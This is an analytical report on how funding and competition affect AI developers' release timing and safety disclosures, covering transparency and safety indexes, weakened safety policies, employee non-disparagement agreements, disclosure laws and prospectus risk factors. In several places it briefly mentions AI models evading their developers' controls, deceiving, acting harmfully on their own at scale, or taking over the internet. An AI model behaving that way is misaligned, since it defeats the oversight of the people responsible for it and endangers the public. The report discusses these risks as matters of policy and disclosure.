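If only 2% of the shifted calendars have an average gap as short as the real one, the real dates are unlikely to be a coincidence. Shifting all the dates together matters because companies space out their releases. Suppose a company raises money every 120 days and releases a model exactly ten days before each of three rounds. If the release dates were independent of each other, the probability of an average gap that short would be about 0.3%. But if the company simply releases a model every 120 days, only the schedule's starting day is left to chance. Eleven of the 120 possible starting days give a gap of ten days or less, so the true probability is about 9%, and the three launches are weak evidence that the company timed its releases around fundraising.

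Researchers would therefore need several years of data from several companies. They should also run the test on the gaps between a company's releases and its rivals' launches. If releases follow rivals' launches closely but have no unusual relation to funding, competition is the better explanation. The test would be most useful if it used the number of days each model spent in safety testing instead of the gaps, since a well-timed launch does no harm if the tests were complete. Developers rarely publish that number.

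Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind. Andrews and Farboodi shifted dates in a similar way, but to test whether bond yields move around releases, not whether companies time releases around funding.

### Models held back

Developers also delay or restrict models, so speed does not always come first. The most important recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available in April 2026 only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of that class to the public, Fable 5, with safeguards.

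Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations. Anthropic can still sell most of the model's abilities to everyone, which limits what it gives up. But for those two months in the spring, it kept its best model from nearly all its customers while raising money and competing with OpenAI and Google.

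OpenAI has delayed models too. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, and released it in August. As Altman pointed out, the company couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it, so caution mattered more than it would have for a model the company could withdraw.

A failed launch can be expensive even when the company can reverse it. US government directives forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models for a time, according to Gangwar, and a withdrawn model earns no revenue. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it faced a new lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% on the day news outlets reported Bard's mistake. Investors who expect such losses should want more testing.

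Stein's point about people who will soon sell shares still applies. A lawsuit may take years, so someone who sells in a funding round that closes next month can leave later shareholders to pay for the harm.

### Whether caution can impress investors

Withholding a model can also advertise it. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is very powerful, and they can't check by using it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. The next month it set up the company that could accept investment, and in November it released the full model. These dates are consistent with a publicity motive but don't prove one, just as the dates of hurried launches don't prove why they were hurried.

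Investors have more reason to believe such a claim if the developer gives up something to make it, or if outsiders can examine the model. Mythos Preview met both conditions to some degree. Anthropic gave up possible sales, and the organisations in Project Glasswing could try the model themselves. The following month investors valued the company at $965 billion. The restriction evidently didn't deter them, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing very quickly, so the valuation doesn't show that they rewarded the company for restricting the model.

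By the time of the listing, Anthropic's founders were citing the episode in their letter to investors as an example of putting safety first, so they must have thought that shareholders would accept it and perhaps admire it. But Anthropic also added safeguards before releasing Fable 5, which fits a real concern about misuse better than a desire for publicity alone. If it had restricted the model only for publicity, it could have released it without new safeguards once the attention faded.

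A restriction is a stronger sign of caution when the company keeps it after a rival releases something similar, because by then the restriction no longer makes the model look unique and customers can go elsewhere. Two months was too short to show much about this.

### Rivals or investors

The evidence is stronger that rivals cause hurried releases than that investors do. Altman's memo was a response to competition, the accounts of shorter testing in 2025 name rival companies, and GPT-4o's launch date is best explained as an attempt to upstage Google. In each case OpenAI wanted customers or attention that might have gone to another company. Fable 5.2 is the launch that most clearly suited investors, but there is no sign that its testers lost any time.

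Investors may still have made the competition more intense. OpenAI could have responded more slowly to Gemini 3 if it had not promised so much money to suppliers, and it made those promises expecting investors to help pay. To show that investors also determined a particular release date, a researcher would need the company's earlier launch plan and a record of who asked to change it. The people who described GPT-4o's testing knew that OpenAI's leaders had set the date, but they did not report what the leaders had discussed with investors.

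## Audits of what developers disclose about safety

Developers rarely publish how long they tested a model, but they publish system cards, safety frameworks and other policies. Outside researchers score what these documents contain. If investors discourage openness about safety, the developers that most need outside money should tend to score worst. But too few companies build leading models for the scores to settle the question.

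### Counting disclosures

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of these models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. 34 indicators concern the data, labour and computing power behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. To earn the point for risk testing, for example, a company must test the model before release and publish the results at release.

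The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
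| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 overstates the decline. In 2025 the team replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. It also added four low-scoring companies, without which the average would have been 49.

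Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into its report. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that reported on themselves averaged 54, against 25 for the rest, partly because they could disclose information that the index team could not find. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

However, some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

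EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, criticised the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index for factual errors, bias against openly released models, and rewarding easy changes to documentation. The stricter 2025 indicators partly address the last complaint. But the index still measures only what companies disclose, so a company that published alarming test results and released the model anyway would earn the point for risk testing.

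### More openness about capability than risk

The economic theory of disclosure predicts that developers will stay silent about safety more often than about capability, and the index provides some evidence for this. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results at release.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report capability results more readily than risk results because capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help people sue the company. That reason has little to do with investors. The differences between companies also count against a simple investor explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic published risk results while raising enormous sums, whereas Google and Meta, which needed investors less, did not meet the standard.

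Smaller companies are also selective about what they disclose. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had completed for American local governments and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Vendors often treated the sheets as marketing and were reluctant to give details because of competition and legal risk. They were writing for public buyers, so companies can have a motive to withhold information even without pressure from shareholders.

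### Grading safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted each letter to a number (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades for each area, and averaged the six area scores.

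The Future of Life Institute has published these overall scores:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | 0.87 (D−) |
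| xAI | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all had higher grades in an edition from winter 2025, but small changes in grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ in 2026 by 0.02 points. If five experts graded an area, a B− instead of a C from one of them would have been enough to raise OpenAI's overall grade. The indicators also change between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) had 42, and its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had 34.

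The experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace a grade back to the evidence. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

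Companies also get credit on some indicators for agreeing with the institute. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer might reasonably decline both.

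The two indexes can move in opposite directions. Meta's transparency score roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, while its safety score rose from 0.65 to 1.06. Whether someone argues that investors have made Meta more or less open can therefore depend on which index they cite.

### When a safety score measures capability

Four of the safety index's 37 indicators are sets of benchmark scores, which raises an older problem. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was in general. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, a weighted average of its results on common capability benchmarks, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, using

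correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 for safety. Two models have moved by one place, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Models' general capabilities had correlations of around 0.8 with their scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer could raise either score by training a more capable model in the usual way, and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this *safetywashing*. By contrast, more capable models looked less safe on WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

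A more truthful model is still an improvement, whatever the cause. But an investor who rewards a developer for a higher truthfulness score is mostly rewarding capability a second time and gives the developer no extra reason to do safety work. Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, so their exact figures may not hold for current models.

### Listed and private developers

At first sight, the transparency index suggests that the stock market encourages disclosure. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta had listed shares when Wan and colleagues scored them, and they averaged 46 points. The eight private companies averaged 37. (Wan and colleagues describe xAI as listed, but it was private at the time.)

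IBM accounts for all of the nine-point gap between listed and private companies. Without it, the listed companies average 34. Also removing the highest-scoring private company, the start-up Writer, lowers the private average to 32, which makes the two groups almost equal. Scores vary so much within each group that the original gap has a standard error of about 15 points. A researcher would need more than 100 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real nine-point gap, and far fewer than that develop leading models.

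In the 2026 safety grades, developers with listed shares scored about the same as those without. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai, which had listed shares when evidence collection ended, average 1.27, while Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not, average 1.28.

Whether a company is publicly listed is a poor measure of how much it depends on investors, but sorting companies by their need for money doesn't reveal a pattern in safety grades either. Anthropic and OpenAI raised the most money and have the best grades, while xAI and Mistral also relied on investors and received failing grades.

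Other differences between companies could easily hide an effect of investors on disclosure. On the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they have more reason to ask how it was made. With only 13 companies, researchers can't separate the effects of customers, country, openness and financing.

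### Late and missing system cards

Individual releases show more clearly what developers leave out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental. Stanford HAI reports that the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. This distinction is reasonable if the model has no dangerous capabilities that earlier models lacked, but readers had to trust OpenAI that it had none.

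xAI's omission was more serious, because the company presented Grok 4 as one of the best models in the world. It released the model on July 9, 2025, and published a model card only in late August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, so for six weeks xAI apparently had results that the public could not see. Until Hendrycks spoke, outsiders were in the position that Dye's theory describes, because they couldn't tell whether xAI had any results to hide. Afterwards they knew that results existed, but not whether they were good or bad.

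Financing doesn't explain the three cases well. xAI had just raised $10 billion and OpenAI had just announced SoftBank's commitment, but Google didn't need investors' money and was late too. All three companies were racing the same rivals, and publishing a card after the launch lets a developer release sooner.

Reviewers for the 2026 safety index mostly found gaps in what developers tested and reported, rather than missing model cards. No company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute assessed. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. xAI published no results on whether its model could carry out AI research. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely. The disclosure was unflattering, but no other company revealed as much about this.

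### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

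The stated reason is that one company's restrictions may protect nobody if a competitor already offers the same dangerous capability. But each promise then becomes only as reliable as the least careful developer. Suppose a company has eight rivals, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸).

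Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe. The new version commits Anthropic to consider a delay if it is leading the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors went ahead. He also denied that the company had given in to market incentives.

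Neither company gave fundraising as a reason, although neither would be likely to admit it. The timing is consistent with that motive, since OpenAI's change came 15 days after SoftBank's announcement and Anthropic's came 12 days after it raised $30 billion. But Anthropic's investors had agreed to pay while the stricter policy was still in force, so the promise to pause evidently didn't deter them, unless the company had privately told them about the coming change. In the same week as the revision, Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, which a company concerned only with revenue would not have done.

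Companies with less need to raise money from investors have also retreated from their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its commitments to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. This pattern is more consistent with competitive pressure than with pressure to raise money.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic now promises to tell the public more about dangers but less about what it will do in response. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the changes as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. The reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, partly because it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

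### Employees with shares to lose

Staff often know about problems that a system card leaves out, but their shares can give them a reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Piper revealed in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their *vested equity*, the stake they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

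For many employees, this stake was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. The threat grew with OpenAI's valuation, because each funding round at a higher price increased what employees stood to lose. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its employee share sales, which were usually their only way to turn a stake into cash.

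Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing this and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

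This is the clearest case of a financial stake discouraging disclosure, but OpenAI used the stake as a threat. No one has shown that investors asked for the agreements. The company may have wanted to protect its reputation with customers or recruits, or lawyers may have copied the terms from other companies' contracts.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public when other channels have failed. The signatories had inside knowledge of these companies, but "financial incentives" could mean sales as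 easily as share prices.

The following month, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up the commission's whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to the authorities. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing such disclosures. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make them.

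By mid-2026, only two of the nine companies in the safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta had shared its policy through the survey, and reviewers praised parts of it but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Even without a threat, employees may not want to lower the value of their own shares. Suppose an employee holds $5 million of stock and thinks publishing a safety concern has a one in five chance of cutting the price by 10%. Their expected loss from publishing is $100,000. A stock market listing makes it harder for the company to block a former employee's sale, but it also lets bad news reduce that person's wealth the same day.

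### Disclosure laws

Governments have begun to require some of this information, whatever investors want. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks.

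The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their frameworks. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at October's annualised rate.

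New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had arranged such audits of its safety tests.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to these models since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure beyond a summary of training data. Developers report most safety information to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice only encourages them to consider publishing it. A regulator may therefore know about a risk that shareholders don't, unless the company has to disclose it in its prospectus.

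### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, two developers also gave outsiders much closer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

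OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

These evaluators can check things that an index based on public documents can't, such as whether a company ran a test and left out the result. But they have access only because the companies agreed to it, unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers and answer to the government. The evaluators may worry about losing that access if they are too critical. Payment could add to the pressure. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay outside testers for earlier work.

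Anthropic made its announcement 11 days before its prospectus became public, so it may have hoped to reassure shareholders as well as critics. If so, investors were encouraging openness. The right to ask for a delay could reduce openness at OpenAI, which is still raising money. An evaluator's report that appears a month late is still useful to regulators and researchers, but an investor who buys shares in the meantime has to decide without it.

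## Prospectuses and enforcement against false AI claims

US securities law dictates much of what goes into a prospectus, and investors can sue over mistakes in it, whereas developers largely decide what to put in a system card. SpaceX and Anthropic each published a prospectus in 2026, so outsiders can compare what the two developers told investors about AI risk. Regulators have punished companies for *AI washing*, which means making false or exaggerated claims to investors about AI, but most of those companies have been small.

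### Why a prospectus is not a blog post

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstated something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show they checked the facts carefully.

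If Anthropic's prospectus contained a serious error, and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60 when it came to light, buyers could claim $23 a share. Claims covering all 980 million shares would total about $22.5 billion, far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's AI safety law. The company could subtract any part of the fall that it proved had another cause.

A false statement carries more legal risk for a company in a prospectus than in a blog post. Investors who sue over a blog post usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, a general anti-fraud rule. They must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

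Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also read drafts of a prospectus and can delay the offering until the company answers their questions. But they don't test models, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The SEC normally publishes its questions and the company's answers at least 20 business days after a review ends, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. These could show whether staff challenged any of Anthropic's safety claims.

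The law also limits how a company can promote its shares before an offering. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing in June, it used a rule that allows only a short notice with basic facts, and gave neither a price nor a number of shares. A company can still meet large investors in private. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was answering questions from potential investors before the prospectus came out. The full prospectus must be public for at least 15 days before the roadshow. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and began its roadshow on November 10, the first day the rule allowed.

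Under these limits, a company preparing to list may still announce products and publish the kind of factual information it already gave its customers, so Anthropic could launch Claude Fable 5.2 the day before its roadshow. Investors could read the launch post's claims about the model, but the post was not part of the prospectus, so the stricter liability did not cover it. Developers usually publish benchmark scores in launch posts, where investors have less legal protection.

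Companies must describe the main dangers to their business in passages called *risk factors*. A specific warning makes it harder for shareholders to argue later that the company misled them, so lawyers have a reason to include every risk they can think of. To discourage this, the SEC has since 2020 required companies whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages.

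A warning offers a company little protection if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the warning. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it warned that its models might evade its controls when it knew they already had.

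### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it listed. But length is a poor measure of candour, because lawyers add warnings for protection and, as Mowshowitz complains, repeat many of them.

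The two companies' warnings also differ in content. The page counts and most of the details about Anthropic in this table come from Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*:

| Subject | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the risk factors | 38 of more than 250 pages | 93 of 335 pages |
| Misuse by people | Illegal or defamatory content, phishing and other cyberattacks | Deadly weapons, cyberattacks, misinformation |
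| Harm from AI acting on its own | Errors and "other issues" with AI agents | Harmful actions "independently and at scale" |
| Threats to humanity's survival | Living on only one planet | AI |

Anthropic tells investors that it may develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warns that a serious accident with another company's model could hurt Anthropic even if its own models had caused no harm. Its most extreme warning, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

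SpaceX's warnings about AI mostly concern offensive or illegal content. The company tells investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit images, misinformation and harassment, which could lead to lawsuits and lost advertisers. Authorities in several countries were already investigating allegations that people had used the company's AI to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The company also faced class actions over these allegations, and it had previously lost access to some markets because of regulatory action. In February 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator opened a large inquiry into Grok's use of personal data.

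SpaceX described these real incidents of harm in some detail and reported setting aside about $530 million for litigation. Critics still complained that the prospectus contained almost nothing about biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

The business risk factors in SpaceX's amended filing of June 1 largely support the critics. They never mention biological weapons, and the phrase "loss of control" refers to rockets flying over populated areas. "AI deception" appears without explanation in a long list of legal problems, next to sycophancy and toxicity. The critics' complaint is less accurate about cyber risks. SpaceX discloses that people have used AI for phishing and other attacks, and it discusses threats to its own systems at length, including the theft of its models. It doesn't discuss the possibility that Grok could find and exploit security flaws by itself.

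The two-page summary is similar. Three of its 25 items are mainly about AI, and they cover regulation, supplies for computing, and the difficulty of absorbing xAI. None covers anything an AI model might do.

SpaceX can't easily defend these gaps by calling AI a minor part of its business. Its AI division accounted for about 61% of its capital spending in 2025, and SpaceX attributes $26.5 trillion of its estimated $28.5 trillion market opportunity to AI. Elon Musk has also said repeatedly in public that AI might destroy humanity. SpaceX's lawyers may have considered that outcome too remote to matter to shareholders, but Anthropic's lawyers evidently chose differently.

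In its prospectus, SpaceX gives no figure for safety spending, saying only that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI. It reports its capital spending on AI to the nearest million dollars ($7,723 million for the first quarter of 2026). Testing costs are therefore the kind of hidden spending that Stein's theory predicts companies will cut. The missing figure isn't evidence that SpaceX cut them, because accounting rules require a figure for capital spending but not for safety testing.

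### A benchmark claim in a prospectus

SpaceX also cited a benchmark when selling its shares. It told investors that Grok reached "frontier-level performance" on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, within two years of Grok's first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. SpaceX did not include a score, a date or a rival's result with the claim.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "frontier-level" means. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond, among the best results reported at the time. If "frontier-level" means close to the best models of the day, Anthropic got there in about a year, well within Grok's two years. If it means scoring nearly 90%, as the best models did in 2025, xAI was probably faster, because Grok 4 came out only 20 months after Grok-1.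 OpenAI could not have been the fastest by either definition, because it released its first models years before GPQA existed.

The claim about speed also favours late starters. A new developer can learn from its rivals' published methods and buy better chips than those rivals started with. Investors could reasonably want to know that xAI caught up quickly, but that doesn't show whether Grok is better than its competitors.

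SpaceX calls Grok one of the most advanced models in the world and says it is improving faster than most, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as peers. But it also discloses that downloads of the Grok app have sometimes fallen, that it has fewer AI customers than some competitors, and that it expects computing infrastructure, not models, to set AI companies apart. A launch post would probably have left out the drops in downloads and the smaller customer base.

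### How to read Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic had legal reasons to mention extinction. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, according to Ortutay. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing leading developers of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts both statements and raises the question of how the company's lawyers would handle the subject. If Anthropic had omitted the risk, shareholders who later lost money could have quoted its own staff against it.

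Legal caution can't fully explain why Anthropic included the warning, though. SpaceX's lawyers could have had the same concern about Musk's public warnings, but they left the subject out. Anthropic therefore had some choice, and including the warning is evidence of candour.

Candour about risk can also help to sell shares. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk has long had little downside for Anthropic and has helped it stand out as the safety-conscious developer. The founders' letter in the prospectus also presents the company, and even its stock market listing, as a way to reduce the dangers of AI. A warning about extinction also implies that the technology is powerful, much as withholding a model does. But The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for the statements in its risk factors, which it makes to people deciding whether to buy its shares.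 That makes them riskier for the company than statements in an interview or an essay.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated the danger because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. In his view, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated keeping AI's goals in line with people's as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A very long list of risks can still understate the danger, because a few sentences about extinction are easy to miss among 69,800 words.

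The form of a prospectus also encourages understatement. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. A risk factor describes harm to the company, so an accident that hurts thousands of people counts only if it leads to lawsuits, new rules or lost sales. Anthropic, for example, warns that safety work may fall behind, and the consequence it names is that this "could adversely affect our business".

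Anthropic seems to have openly acknowledged extreme risks but been restrained about their importance. If it softened its language to reassure shareholders, that would be evidence that capital markets affect what a developer discloses about safety. But the restraint may simply reflect the dull, cautious prose that lawyers tend to write for any company. Researchers could separate the two explanations by tracking how Anthropic describes the same risks in documents not meant for investors, such as its system cards. If those descriptions also became milder after the listing, the format of a prospectus could not be the reason.

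### Slowing down and public anger

Before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earned from its best models. The founders' letter partly addresses this by keeping open the option of moving more slowly.

Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document shows Anthropic to be much less willing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it won't on its own slow development of the most advanced models, because it thinks a slowdown would work only if the whole industry took part. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since the founders reserve a right that, under the business plan, they aren't expected to use. An investor who read both would reasonably expect Anthropic to keep up with its competitors.

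Competition is Anthropic's reason for not slowing down alone, and it was also the company's reason for weakening its safety policy in February. Still, shareholders now have a written plan to compare with its conduct. If Anthropic did slow down alone, the founders could cite their letter in response to investors who brought up everything the company had told them about the need to stay ahead.

The company also treats its public standing as a financial risk. Its risk factors include its relations with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation, according to Nolan. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported shortly before publication that Anthropic would name public hostility to its products and to data centres as a key risk. SpaceX warns that if people come to see AI as very disruptive, "societal concerns or unrest" could lead to restrictions on its business.

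Warnings like these give shareholders a reason to care about safety, because an accident could turn voters and regulators against a company. They give the company an equally good reason to spend money on public relations, and a prospectus doesn't commit it to either.

### Objections before SpaceX's listing

SpaceX listed on schedule despite objections from an investment group and a senator. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, warned potential buyers about an inflated valuation and poor transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering until investors were protected, citing "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*.

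These objections were mainly about money and control. They show that some shareholders wanted more disclosure, but are weak evidence that investors asked for safer AI.

A former employee made a more direct complaint about safety. On June 9, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, the engineer Devin Kim sued SpaceX and xAI in California. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), which relays TechCrunch, reports that Kim left xAI in September 2025 and claims the company fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he repeatedly criticised xAI for neglecting safety while developing Grok, and worried especially that the model could incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when the report appeared.

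Kim has not proved these claims. If they are true, someone at xAI had raised the danger of such weapons at least eight months before SpaceX published risk factors that don't mention it. Shareholders suing over the omission would still have to show that the danger was important to the company's value and that leaving it out made the prospectus misleading.

### Run-rates and reported revenue

A prospectus also lets investors check a company's earlier revenue claims. Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate in May equals about $3.9 billion a month, but its reported revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026 averaged $2.7 billion a month.

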